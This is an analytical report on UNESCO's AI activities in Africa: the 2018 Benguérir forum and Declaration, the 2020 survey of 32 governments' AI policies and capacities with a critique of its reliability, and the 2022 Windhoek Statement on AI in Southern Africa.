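# UNESCO's AI work in Africa: the Benguérir forum, the needs assessment survey and the Windhoek Statement

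## Priority Africa and the 2018 forum in Benguérir

UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa since 2018. It held its first forum on AI in Africa in Benguérir, Morocco, in December of that year. In 2020 it surveyed African governments about their AI policies, laws and skills, and 32 countries answered. In September 2022 a forum in Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, produced a statement on AI in Southern Africa. Because of the kind of organisation UNESCO is, none of this placed a legal duty on any government.

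### What UNESCO can and cannot do

UNESCO is a specialised agency of the United Nations that works on education, the sciences, culture, and communication and information. The countries that belong to it are called Member States. UNESCO's *Medium-Term Strategy 2022-2029* (2022) lists five functions: generating ideas and policy advice, collecting data and statistics, setting norms and standards, promoting cooperation between states, and building capacity, which in practice means training people and helping institutions carry out policies. The list does not include enforcement. UNESCO can draft a model policy, convene ministers and train their civil servants, but it cannot fine a government or oblige a parliament to pass a law.

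UNESCO's standards include conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which are not binding. *UNESCO instruments*, by Right to Education, explains that states still have a political and moral obligation to act on a recommendation, and a UNESCO committee monitors whether they do.

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding standard. UNESCO's Member States adopted it on 23 November 2021, according to the cover of the official French edition, *Recommandation sur l'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle* (2022). Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, had launched the project in 2018, according to a UNESCO release that India Education Diary reprinted as *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. When the Benguérir forum met, UNESCO intended to write the Recommendation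 but had not yet done so. The drafters later held regional and national consultations, and their text covered subjects including bias, privacy, freedom of expression, education and the digital divide. They also planned an Ethical Impact Assessment to check AI systems against human rights and human dignity.

### Africa as a global priority

Africa is one of UNESCO's two global priorities, alongside gender equality. Priority Africa is a standing commitment to put the continent first across all UNESCO programmes, and it is much older than UNESCO's interest in AI. Kandyomunda, Millard and Besaiso (2021) trace it to 1984 in *Evaluation of UNESCO's Operational Strategy for Priority Africa (2014-2021)*. A framework for programmes followed in 1989, and the medium-term strategy for 2008 to 2013 named Africa a global priority.

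In 2013 the Member States adopted an operational strategy for Priority Africa, covering 2014 to 2021. Its six flagship programmes were broad themes meant to raise the priority's profile and attract funding. AI had no flagship of its own and came under the third, on science, technology and innovation, as Sibal and Neupane (2021) note in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*, UNESCO's report on the 2020 questionnaire. The current strategy, for 2022 to 2029, has five flagships. The fourth concerns new and emerging technologies, and its full title includes putting the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into effect, according to a progress report by UNESCO's regional office for Southern Africa.

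Being named in a flagship's title does not bring a budget, however, and the earlier flagships had a mixed record. Kandyomunda and his co-evaluators found that Member States widely supported Priority Africa, but their delegations did not perceive its effects on the continent. Every group the evaluators consulted thought the flagships were too vague. UNESCO's programme sectors (its departments for education, culture and so on) had to find part of the money for them and raise the rest from outside, and most interviewees thought the flagships had received too little. The evidence is limited because only nine of the National Commissions, the bodies that link each African country to UNESCO, answered the evaluators' survey, but the interviews and documents supported the same conclusions. UNESCO's management accepted all eight recommendations, including a call for fewer and more concrete flagships,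 though the number fell only from six to five. Delegations did name AI among the examples of UNESCO work in Africa that had gone well.

### The forum of 12 and 13 December 2018

UNESCO organised the forum with Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, which hosted it on its campus in Benguérir, a town near Marrakech. Microsoft supported the event. ITEdgeNews published UNESCO's advance announcement, and Bazza (2018) reported it in *UNESCO Forum in Morocco to Examine Artificial Intelligence Challenges*. The organisers said that ministers, companies, researchers, international and regional bodies and civil society groups would attend. The opening speakers were to be Azoulay, the Moroccan education minister Saïd Amzazi, and Zohour Alaoui, President of UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its Member States. Round tables and thematic sessions were to cover AI as a tool for development, the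 future of AI in Africa, and the ethical questions it raised for the continent.

More than 200 "digital actors" took part, according to the broadcaster Africanews, which did not say how many represented governments. The number of government representatives affects how much weight the forum's final text can carry.

The organisers recognised that AI was already in use in Africa. Their announcement mentioned smartphone applications that helped pupils with school work and others that monitored the breathing of newborn babies in maternity wards. They worried that such initiatives were few and that they raised unsettled questions about private data, freedom of expression, responsibility and the replacement of human labour.

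Azoulay saw skills as the central problem. Africanews (2018) quotes her asking how to train children, then young adults, then adults throughout their lives. UNESCO puts the average age in Africa below 20, so training children is the largest part of that task, and it falls to government-run school systems.

Amzazi was the more confident speaker. He said that some 350 million Africans had access to smartphones and that he expected the number to double by 2020. He also pointed to cloud computing, which let young African programmers rent computing power over the internet instead of buying servers and software licences up front. He thought those costs had been holding back their "creative genius".

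Firmin Matoko, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Priority Africa and External Relations, identified the obvious weakness in this argument. A rented server is useful only to someone with a connection, and connectivity was still a problem in Africa. The figures circulating at the forum were imprecise. Africanews put internet access at 20 per cent of the population, or roughly 260 million people, well below Amzazi's count of those with smartphones. Both numbers may be wrong, or many of the phones may have been offline much of the time. Either way, Matoko's objection stands, and in February 2025 UNESCO (2025) still described extending broadband to underserved areas as essential.

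### The quarrel over research money

Ebénézer Njoh Mouelle, a Cameroonian philosopher, criticised governments most sharply. According to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, he said in his speech that Africa has no voice in the future of AI because its governments do not invest in academic research on AI and machine learning. He wanted governments to lead and to fund research carried out by Africans for Africans. Ikram Chairi, a machine-learning researcher at the host university, agreed that research was critical. She argued that without it Africa could neither seize the opportunities of AI nor deal with the ethical questions it raises there.

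In line with Njoh Mouelle's diagnosis, other experts at the forum said that private companies drive most of the activity that leads to the adoption of AI and that African governments had shown little interest. BusinessDay supports the point with publication counts from the 2018 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Europe produced 28 per cent of AI papers in 2017, China 25 per cent and the United States 17 per cent, and Africa did not appear. These figures are limited evidence because they leave 30 per cent of the world's papers unaccounted for, and a region's absence from an index does not measure what its researchers wrote. The omission does show that people could easily describe the state of AI research in 2018 without mentioning Africa, which is close to what Njoh Mouelle meant by having no voice.

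The complaint reflected a disagreement about strategy. Experts in Benguérir warned against relying on "leapfrogging", a popular idea in development policy that poor countries can skip a stage of technology that richer ones went through. They said African countries could not risk waiting in the hope of leapfrogging later. Several African countries had skipped a stage in the early 2000s, when they went straight to mobile phones without having built many landlines. The African Union later took up the idea in its digital strategy for 2020 to 2030, as Sibal and Neupane report.

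The warning seems right, at least for research. A country can import handsets and masts and have a working network within a few years, but it cannot acquire a generation of its own researchers, or data in its own languages, that way. The leapfrogging argument is stronger for using AI tools that others have built, and Amzazi's remarks about the cloud are in effect a version of it.

### The Benguérir Declaration

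At the end of the second day, the participants unanimously adopted the Benguérir Declaration, which UNESCO also published as the forum's outcome statement. The description below relies on a two-sentence summary by Sibal and Neupane and a longer account in BusinessDay, not on the full text.

Participants resolved to promote human-centred AI in Africa as a means of development, based on universal ethical principles and human rights standards. They called on the African Union, the regional economic communities (blocs of neighbouring states), governments, universities, professional associations, companies, civil society and international organisations, especially UNESCO, to promote AI that is "rights based, open, accessible" through an approach that involves many kinds of stakeholder. UNESCO already used these four principles to assess countries' internet policies, which suggests that it had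 considerable influence on the wording.

To African governments the participants made more specific requests, of which BusinessDay lists five:

1. Make AI part of national development policies and strategies, so that it helps economies to emerge on the basis of African cultures, values and knowledge.
2. Use AI to improve education, above all in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, as well as research and innovation, and go on strengthening education for citizenship.
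3. Use technology against terrorism, violent extremism and other forms of violence.
4. Promote the humanities, the social sciences, and media and AI literacy, so that people learn to think critically about AI.
5. Hold a dialogue with social groups, scientists and companies in order to develop an ethical framework that protects autonomy, privacy, human dignity and freedom from stigma and discrimination.

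An outsider could most easily check whether the first request has been met, since a government either has a national strategy that mentions AI or does not. The second and fourth answer Azoulay's question about skills, but only in general terms. Njoh Mouelle got half of what he wanted, because the requests include research but the summaries give no figure for what governments should spend on it. Employment is not among the five requests, although both the advance announcement and the press coverage presented it as one of the main fears about AI. BusinessDay's list is a selection, however, and the full text may well address employment.

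The third request can conflict with the fifth. A government that uses AI to find extremists will usually do so by monitoring what people write, where they go and whom they talk to, and a framework for privacy and non-discrimination is meant to protect people from exactly this kind of use. Neither summary contains a rule for deciding between the two aims when they conflict, so a government and its critics could both cite the Declaration in a dispute over a surveillance programme.

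Neither summary mentions a deadline, a sum of money or a body to follow up the requests. Sibal and Neupane refer to "a detailed list of actions", so the full text may be more exact than the summaries. It would still have modest standing, because the forum's participants, many of them from companies, universities and civil society, adopted it unanimously but committed only themselves. By contrast, UNESCO's Member States vote on its recommendations, and a committee then asks them what they have done in response.

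### What the forum fed into

The most ambitious claim for the forum comes from CSEFRS, Morocco's advisory council on education. Its brochure for a conference in Rabat, *L'intelligence artificielle levier de transformation de l'éducation, de la formation* (2023), credits the forum and its Declaration with laying the foundations of a pan-African strategy. The council was not neutral, because one of its members, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, also headed AI Movement, a centre at the university that had hosted the forum. The council's evidence, that UNESCO was coordinating projects with the university and AI Movement under the fourth flagship of Priority Africa, is narrower than its claim. The partnership did last, and after a further forum in Rabat in 2024, UNESCO (2024) announced that it and AI Movement would train African civil servants.

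The organisers hoped the forum would enrich the debate before an international conference on AI in March 2019, and UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* lists it among the events that led up to that conference. UNESCO also drew on the forum's discussions for the questionnaire it sent to African governments in 2020. Other sources included a UNESCO study of AI and knowledge societies, a map of AI activity in the global South and a survey of African universities, and it is not possible to say which questions came from Benguérir.

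The forum's link to the later survey is easier to trace through AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development), a project to build a network of AI researchers in Africa. The project was first presented publicly at the forum, in a plenary session on access to information and knowledge, according to AI4D's *Positive feedback to Network idea in Morocco* (2018). Davor Orlic of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a charity that promotes open education and AI research, presented it with Ruhiya Kristine Seward of the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. The survey report acknowledges both organisations. The Canadian centre helped to pay for the survey and the foundation supported it, as part of what Sibal and Neupane call an ongoing collaboration with the AI4D network.

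UNESCO also joined AI4D in a project to create datasets in African languages. These make up about 30 per cent of the world's living languages (2,144 out of 7,111), yet developers had very little text or speech in them to train AI systems on. The partners may have first met in Benguérir, or they may only have announced there what they had already agreed. Either way, the project did on a small scale what Njoh Mouelle had asked for, although he had wanted African governments to pay for such work and the money came from a Canadian funder and a UN agency.

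## The needs assessment survey: method, findings and reliability

After the Benguérir forum, nobody had a good count of what African governments were doing about AI. Several organisations kept databases of national AI policies, but Sibal and Neupane found little in them about Africa, so they surveyed the governments. Their report was out by 4 February 2021 and describes the position in 2020, the year to which all survey figures below refer.

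### How UNESCO ran the survey

In November 2019 UNESCO asked its AI Task Team, a group of more than 60 specialists, to comment on a draft of the survey that drew partly on the Benguérir discussions. UNESCO's Africa Department and an academic chair at Royal Holloway, University of London, then suggested further changes. The final version had 34 questions in six sections, which covered the respondent's position, awareness of AI in the country, national priorities, the people and institutions available to govern AI, existing laws, and partnerships. Some questions had many parts (in one, respondents rated 13 policy areas), so a complete response contained 91 data points.

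UNESCO put the questionnaire online in English and French on 5 March 2020 and meant to close it a month later. It relied on the National Commissions to pass the questionnaire on to whichever authority dealt with AI. Because of COVID-19, UNESCO extended the deadline to 30 June, and 13 field offices followed up with commissions and ministries. By then UNESCO had received 121 responses, but only 48 were complete. These came from 32 of the continent's 54 countries. The respondents listed in the report's annex add up to 46, not 48, and Sibal and Neupane do not explain the difference.

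Each country counted once in the totals. Seven countries had sent more than one complete response (Namibia sent five and Nigeria four). For these, Sibal and Neupane used the response from the ministry or department responsible for information and communication technology (ICT) or, if there was none, from the only government body that had replied. For the other 25 countries, they used the only response they had, whoever had written it.

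Morocco, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius are not among the 32 countries that answered the survey. Morocco had hosted the forum, and in 2019 UNESCO had organised workshops on AI and fairness in Kenya at the Deep Learning Indaba, the yearly meeting of Africa's machine-learning researchers. The Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks governments by how well prepared they are to use AI in public services, placed Mauritius, Egypt and South Africa ahead of the rest of Africa in 2020 (Connecting Africa, *Mauritius, Egypt and SA are Africa's most AI ready*). Of those three, only Egypt answered the survey. The survey's totals may therefore make the continent look less prepared than it was, although Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda did take part.

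### What the governments reported

| Position reported in 2020 | Countries (of 32) |
|---|---|
| AI is a priority in the national development plan | 21 |
| A legal framework protects personal data | 22 |
| The law protects people against algorithmic bias and discrimination | 9 |
| The country lacks people able to handle the ethics of AI | 26 |
| The country has no legal framework for AI and lacks people to deal with the legal questions | 19 |
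| The government has taken steps to train its own staff | 5 |
| The judiciary has taken steps to train judges and lawyers | 2 |
| The legislature has taken steps to train its members | 1 |
| Links to global AI research networks are weak or absent | 31 |

Twenty-two countries had data protection law, but only nine reported protection against algorithmic bias, which arises when an automated system treats some groups worse than others. A bank can comply with a data protection law, which governs how it may collect and use customers' details, and still run a scoring system that turns down women more often than men. Sibal and Neupane warn that the 22 laws may need updating for uses of this kind, but they did not ask the governments about it.

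The answers on research support much of what Njoh Mouelle had said in Benguérir. Sixteen countries reported limited contact between their own AI researchers and those abroad, and another 15 reported none. Twenty-two had limited research facilities and too few researchers. Sibal and Neupane also cite a figure from the 2019 AI Index, in which sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 0.3 per cent of the world's citations of AI journal articles between 2014 and 2018. No government said it had both the datasets needed to train AI systems and enough people to develop new ones, and 16 said they had neither.

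Teaching was somewhat further along. Universities had specialised AI courses in seven countries and were developing them in eight more. Twelve countries had no specific measures but wanted some. Cameroon had opened its first AI training centre, which aimed to start with 100 students. A respondent from Sudan wrote that universities there provided a reasonable amount of AI education, but that their research had very little impact on government or society.

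### Priorities and requests for help

The questionnaire listed 13 policy areas and asked governments whether each was important and whether it was urgent. Data protection and data governance came top, with 23 countries calling them both urgent and important. Economic growth followed with 22, then start-ups and education with 21 each. Research and environmental protection had 18 each, although Sibal and Neupane leave the environment out of their list of areas that more than half the countries rated both urgent and important.

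Only ten countries rated the effect of AI on jobs both urgent and important, and another 16 rated it important but not urgent. The fears about jobs around the Benguérir forum would suggest a higher ranking. Perhaps ministries in 2020 saw few AI systems replacing workers and were dealing with data protection bills. Measures against bias and discrimination in automated decisions ranked last, with seven countries giving them the top rating, yet 16 gave that rating to gender bias in AI, which is one form of the same problem.

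The urgency rating is limited as a guide to priorities because respondents could mark every area as urgent. Sibal and Neupane name the countries that gave urgent ratings for eight of the 13 areas. Benin, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe, Togo and Zimbabwe appear under all eight. Their answers raise the total for each of these areas but don't show what those governments would do first if money were short.

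UNESCO also asked what help the governments wanted from it. All 32 asked for capacity building, 27 for help in building partnerships, 26 for policy advice, 21 for standards and 17 for support on gender equality. Twenty-five wanted training for government officials, 29 for parliaments and 29 for the judiciary.

Sibal and Neupane present these requests as a corrective to digital capacity building that the UN Secretary-General had criticised as "supply-driven as opposed to needs-based". A survey of needs is an obvious but partial answer to that criticism. The options were things that UNESCO already did, and governments gave up nothing by asking for them, so the unanimous request for capacity building is not very informative. The lower figures are more informative. Twenty-six countries called gender bias in AI important, but only 17 wanted UNESCO's help with gender equality, so at least nine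 saw a problem and did not ask UNESCO to work on it.

### Who answered for each country

Sibal and Neupane describe their respondents as government designees who knew about AI policy or worked on it. Their list of institutions only partly fits this description. About a third of the countries answered through a ministry or department for ICT, posts or telecommunications. Universities answered for Benin, Comoros and Rwanda, and a university journalism department answered for Eswatini. Zimbabwe sent two responses, one from a national committee of UNESCO's Information for All Programme and one from the Zimbabwe Library Association, which the annex lists together with the education ministry.

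Equatorial Guinea is the most awkward case, because its Ministry for Culture, Tourism and Arts Promotion filled in the questionnaire and gave several of the survey's rarest answers. It was the only country to report training for legislators, and one of two to report training for judges. The other was Rwanda, where a university had replied. Equatorial Guinea was also one of six countries that reported no shortage of people able to handle AI ethics. It is the only country that Sibal and Neupane do not name among the 31 with weak or absent links to global research networks, so it must be the one that reported sustained contact.

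Egypt had a National AI Council and paid for master's and doctoral scholarships in AI, but it reported a shortage of people for AI ethics and limited research links. Equatorial Guinea may have been ahead of Egypt on these points, but its only complete response came from a culture ministry, which is not well placed to know.

A different doubt concerns Namibia, which is among the 22 countries counted as having a legal framework for data protection. When UNESCO presented the survey, Namibia's ambassador, Albertus Aochamub, said that no policy governed AI in his country except the Telecommunication Act of 2007, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO launches Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*. He also praised the survey for capturing gaps in areas such as data protection. His remark about the Act concerned AI policy, so it does not directly contradict Namibia's survey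 response, but it suggests that the respondent may have counted general provisions as a data protection framework.

### Thirteen strategies

The number of national AI strategies is the easiest figure to check, since a government that has launched one will normally have published it. Sibal and Neupane state that 13 of the 32 countries had launched AI strategies: Cameroon, Congo, Egypt, Eswatini, the Gambia, Ghana, Madagascar, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. But a few pages later they note that Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe had described their work on strategy and policy as under way and not yet available online.

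Later reports support the note, not the count. Zambia's technology and science ministry launched the country's AI strategy in November 2024, according to *Zambia Unveils AI Strategy to Accelerate Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (Ranjan, 2024). *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens* (Nyakundi and Chetty, 2025) gives the same month. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched Zimbabwe's strategy on 13 March 2026, according to UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*. Uganda's ICT ministry was still consulting interested groups about its strategy on 12 March 2026, the newspaper New Vision reported.

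Ghana had no finished AI strategy when it answered UNESCO's survey in 2020, but its strategy is harder to date. Penplusbytes' *Putting the Spotlight on Ghana's AI Strategy* (2024) describes a strategy that the government developed in 2022 with foreign and local partners, while *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, an online database of national AI policies, gives 2023 as the starting year. President John Dramani Mahama launched a national strategy on 24 April 2026, according to the Ministry of Communications' *Ghana launches national AI strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026), and the news site iAfrica called it Ghana's first.

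The same seems to hold for nearly all the others. Connecting Africa reported that when the 2020 readiness index came out, Mauritius was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that had published an AI strategy. Mauritius did not answer the survey, and 12 of the 13 countries that did are in sub-Saharan Africa. The other is Egypt, whose strategy the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates to 2020 and TechCabal's *Are African governments ready for Artificial Intelligence?* dates to mid-2021. So at most one of the 13 had a published strategy at the time.

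The respondents may have answered honestly. The figures come from a part of the report about "ongoing initiatives" to guide the development of AI, and a strategy in preparation is an ongoing initiative. Sibal and Neupane probably turned this work in progress into strategies "launched". Some respondents may also have had a broader plan in mind. Congo's main document, for example, was Vision Congo Digital 2025, a general digital plan that the government had adopted in 2019. The data also gave reason to doubt the figures. Ten of the 13 countries also appear on a list of those where a single agency worked on particular areas and ministries had yet to develop a coordinated response, even though coordinating ministries is a large part of the purpose of a national strategy.

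The 13 countries differed only slightly from the other 19 respondents in how soon or how often they went on to publish strategies, so there is little reason to treat the 2020 count as a measure of intention or a forecast. In the OECD's table of strategies as of April 2026, five of the 13 had adopted one (Egypt, Ghana, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe), as had five of the other 19 (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Lesotho, Nigeria and Rwanda). Seven of the 13 do not appear in the table. The table is imperfect, since it lists Lesotho both as having adopted a strategy and as still developing one, and gives Zimbabwe two dates, 2023 and 2026. The OECD may also have overlooked strategies in the missing countries.

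### The authors' reply

Sibal and Neupane admit much of this in general terms. They say that respondents came from such different institutions that some may not have known enough to answer every question with authority, and that 32 countries cannot give a complete picture of Africa's needs. They decline to compare countries and present totals to show needs that governments share.

This is a good reply where the totals are lopsided. If 26 countries out of 32 lack people to handle AI ethics, three or four mistaken answers would not change the conclusion, and the same is true of the 31 with poor research links. The reply does not help with the small numbers. The finding on legislators comes from a single culture ministry, and if its answer was wrong, the true figure was zero. The reply also fails where respondents erred in the same direction, as they seem to have done over strategies, because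 such errors add up instead of cancelling out. The answers about shortages may be biased too, since a respondent who hopes for UNESCO's help has some reason to describe a large gap.

The survey is therefore better evidence of what governments lacked than of what they had. Evidence of what they lacked was also more useful to UNESCO, which needed to decide what support to offer.

### The recommendations and what UNESCO built

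Sibal and Neupane addressed their recommendations jointly to governments, intergovernmental organisations and development organisations. This made sense for problems that no single body could solve, but it left most of the recommendations without a clear owner. Four were concrete enough to follow up:

- An AI policy toolkit would give governments policy instruments for science, education, culture and communication to draw on in their national AI policies.
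- Training modules for judges and other judicial staff would cover both the legal questions that AI raises and the use of AI by courts and police.
- New and richer training datasets would come from competitions and public repositories.
- Regional working groups, led by governments and set up with the African Union and the regional economic communities, would each take on a shared priority.

UNESCO had started work on two of these before the report appeared. The AI4D project on African-language datasets was under way, and UNESCO and its partners were developing an online course on AI and the rule of law. The course built on earlier ones about freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, which had trained more than 17,000 judicial staff in Latin America and Africa since 2014. The survey therefore did not prompt either project, though the 29 requests for judicial training were a good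 reason to continue the course.

UNESCO had less control over regional working groups, because they needed governments to lead them. The African Union already had a working group on AI, which was drafting a common African strategy, and Sibal and Neupane suggested adding groups for particular subjects. As for the toolkit, UNESCO and the organisation i4Policy published a guide in 2022 with ten building blocks for inclusive AI policy design. The guide deals with how to bring different groups into policymaking, so it is narrower than a toolkit of policy instruments for four fields.

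A competency framework for civil servants, which was not among the four products, had the clearest link to the survey. UNESCO's *Torchbearers of Digital Governance in Africa*, a paper for the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, presents the framework as a response to the needs that the 32 countries had reported. A working group of the UN Broadband Commission, co-chaired by UNESCO and the telecommunications company Nokia, had developed it. The framework groups the skills that officials need under three headings: planning and design, the use and governance of data, and management and execution. Planning and design, for instance, includes strategic foresight, in which officials work through several "what-if" scenarios before they settle on a policy. Each skill has levels of proficiency, so that a ministry can compare the skills its staff have with those they need.

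Twenty-seven of the 32 governments had taken no direct steps to train their own staff in AI, so the framework addressed a need. But it only describes skills, and UNESCO left governments to adapt it and build training programmes around it, which is hard for a ministry without trainers. The framework is also for civil servants, whereas the countries had asked most often for training in parliaments and courts.

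## The Windhoek forum and its Statement

African ministers responsible for ICT met in Windhoek on 4 November 2021, nine months after UNESCO presented its survey. AI was a side topic, and New Era's *Mushelenga calls for more investment in ICT* reported that their main task was to affirm support for Windhoek+30, a declaration on information as a public good. The digital rights organisation CIPESA (2025) explains that in 2021 Windhoek+30 extended to the digital age the principles of the 1991 Windhoek Declaration on independent and pluralistic media. The Windhoek Statement, which is about AI, followed in 2022.

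UNESCO's *Los ministros de TIC en África se comprometen a apoyar la implementación* (2021) reports participants from 13 African countries and names ministers from five: Angola, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa. According to NBC Namibia's *Africa ICT Ministers Forum started in Windhoek*, they met virtually. Prateek Sibal, one of the survey's two authors, moderated a session on how to regulate AI while encouraging innovation.

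As South Africa's communications minister, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni doubted in *Artificial intelligence regulation while encouraging innovation* that African governments could begin to regulate AI, asking what they would be regulating without a clear policy. She wanted African countries to coordinate instead of competing, and suggested a centre of excellence in AI with specialised regional branches. She did not mention the survey. She revived the idea of leapfrogging, which experts in Benguérir had warned against, and said that South African banks and car makers had already shown its effect. These are weak examples of skipping a stage, because both are established industries that added a new technology to what they had.

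Tabani Moyo directed the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), a press freedom organisation. In *Towards affordable, accessible and available internet in Southern Africa* (2021), he told the ministers that new cybersecurity laws in the region threatened free expression and privacy. People in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Namibia and Malawi, he said, feared that their governments were already using such laws for surveillance. Zimbabwe's bill combined cybersecurity with data protection, and Moyo wanted a separate law for each.

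### The forum of September 2022

UNESCO held the Southern Africa sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence (SARFAI) in the same city ten months later, from 7 to 9 September 2022. The 2018 Benguérir forum had called for such meetings in each part of Africa, according to Tapo, Traoré and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Intelligence in Africa*. Governments would use them to draft strategies and action plans suited to their own region, and work towards a strategy for the whole continent. SARFAI was the first of these meetings, held almost four years after the Benguérir forum.

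Namibia's Ministry of Higher Education, Technology and Innovation hosted the forum, whereas the ICT ministry had received the ministers in 2021. The theme was "Towards a sustainable development-oriented and ethical use of artificial intelligence". According to New Era's *Forum to interrogate ethical artificial intelligence*, the organisers aimed the forum at the nine countries of UNESCO's Southern Africa sub-region, which the newspaper did not list. Other members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc of 16 states, could attend as observers. The organisers also linked the forum to a national conference on AI in Namibia, because President Hage Geingob had set up a task force to assess how ready the country was for new technologies.

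Much of the discussion was about how to put the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into practice, according to MISA's *AI Report on Southern Africa*. Participants looked at the Ethical Impact Assessment, which is for individual AI systems, and the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which is used to assess how well a country's laws, society, education and science, economy and infrastructure prepare it to apply the Recommendation.

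Itah Kandjii-Murangi, the host ministry's minister, spoke on the first day. The Namibia Economist's *Kandjii-Murangi says Africa should look at how AI can power blue, green* reports her argument that societies will embrace AI only if it offers tangible solutions to development problems, such as youth unemployment, food shortages, health care and climate change. She wanted policymakers to ask whether the AI they were promoting had built-in biases and whether it was the right technology for the problem. She also described a dilemma for countries of the global South, which have to balance consuming technology against the need to close gaps in developing it.

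Kandjii-Murangi added that Africa could claim to have development-oriented AI only if the technology did not violate any cultural values in the places it was meant to benefit. Taken literally, this condition is too strict, because people in the same community disagree about their values and some customs conflict with human rights or gender equality. A lending app that gives women credit without asking for a husband's consent, for example, may offend local custom and still be worth having. She may have meant only that developers should understand the people they are building for, which is closer to what the summaries of the Statement say.

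### Who adopted the Statement

The accounts differ on who adopted the Windhoek Statement. MISA names seven countries: Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It calls them co-hosts of the forum, although UNESCO, SADC and the Namibian press mention only Namibia as host. In a 2024 progress report, UNESCO's regional office for Southern Africa wrote that "the participating ministers" had endorsed the Statement, but did not name them or their countries. SADC (2023) reported only that the forum had adopted it.

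All three accounts can be true if ministers from seven countries endorsed a text that the whole forum then adopted. UNESCO's wording supports the claim that ministers were involved, but it does not confirm MISA's list. The list has some indirect support, because the six countries where UNESCO later piloted the RAM are those on the list except Zambia, but UNESCO may have chosen them for other reasons.

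If MISA is right, two of the nine countries in the sub-region did not adopt the Statement. They were probably Eswatini and Lesotho, where UNESCO's regional office also runs projects. Both had sent ministers to the 2021 meeting. It is unclear from the accounts whether they stayed away in 2022, sent officials without authority to adopt a text, or objected to something in it.

It matters whether ministers or the forum as a whole adopted the Statement, because the forum also included AI experts, business leaders and civil society groups, who could agree to a text but not draft a bill for parliament. A minister's endorsement makes someone inside a government responsible for the text, but it is not a cabinet decision and does not commit the finance ministry.

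### What the Statement contains

UNESCO has published the Statement, but the description below relies on summaries of it. The fullest is in *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

According to SADC, the Statement recognises that AI is fast transforming the world and the future of humanity. It says that AI blurs the boundaries between the physical, digital and biological worlds and influences how people think, interact and make decisions. The language about boundaries is common in writing on the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for the combined arrival of AI, robotics, genetic engineering and similar technologies. Geingob's task force also used this label.

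According to CIPIT, the Statement recommends that governments develop data governance and AI in ways that reflect local values and conditions, and that they update their laws and policies. It also calls on them to invest in closing connectivity gaps and to set up innovation hubs where people can acquire AI skills. In education, it emphasises science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics. It favours wider participation so that the resulting technology suits the places where people use it.

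The recommendation on law is the easiest to check because it includes passing data protection legislation to cover the personal data used in making and using AI. Namibia, which hosted the forum, had still not enacted its 2023 Data Protection Bill, according to CIPIT, which drew on a UNESCO report published in 2025. This adds to the doubt about Namibia's answer on data protection in the 2020 survey.

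Passing a law would not be enough, because a government could formally satisfy the recommendation with an act like Zimbabwe's bill, which covered data protection but, as Moyo warned in 2021, also entrenched surveillance. All four countries where he described fears of surveillance are on MISA's list of adopters. It is unclear from the summaries whether the Statement sets any standard for the content of data protection laws, such as an independent regulator or limits on what the police may collect.

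The recommendation on connectivity addresses a concern that Firmin Matoko raised in Benguérir. It is likely to be among the most expensive recommendations, and the summaries include no source of funding for it.

According to MISA, the Statement's main regional proposal is a Southern African framework to coordinate work on the Recommendation. The organisers had planned for something like this, as Petrus reported before the forum in *Namibia to host artificial intelligence forum* that the event would encourage thinking about a southern African framework on AI. The summaries do not specify what form the framework would take, such as a standing committee, a set of common rules or a shared training programme. They also do not list separate requests to UNESCO or SADC, apart from the plan to take the text to SADC's ministers.

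The Government AI Readiness Index rankings reproduced by MISA place South Africa 77th out of 181 countries, Botswana 110th, Mozambique 172nd and Malawi 174th. Regional coordination could let small ministries in low-ranked countries borrow expertise and model laws from their neighbours instead of starting alone. But the gap also makes common rules harder to write, since a duty that South Africa's regulators could enforce might go unenforced in Malawi.

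The proposal may owe as much to UNESCO as to the governments. In June 2024 UNESCO (2024) described a forum for eastern Africa as continuing the work of the one in Namibia. It reported that participants adopted a Nairobi Statement calling for a coordination mechanism in East Africa to support the Recommendation. Different governments made almost the same request two years apart, so UNESCO, which organised both forums, probably helped draft both statements. This does not make the earlier request insincere, but it is a reason not to treat it as evidence that seven governments independently reached the same conclusion.

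### Legal force and the route to SADC

The Windhoek Statement is not legally binding. A forum cannot make law for the countries whose ministers attend it, and none of the accounts mentions a process of signature and ratification or a threshold for entry into force. SADC has binding agreements of its own. At the ministerial meeting that discussed SARFAI, for example, it reported that 11 states had signed a charter to establish an organisation for women in science, engineering and technology, which gave the charter the two-thirds majority it needed to enter into force.

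The summaries also mention no budget, no deadline for governments and no body responsible for the coordination framework, though the full text may be more exact. According to MISA, the SADC states involved, this time including Mauritius, agreed to send the Statement to the 2023 joint meeting of SADC ministers for education and training and for science, technology and innovation, where the ministers were to discuss and accept it.

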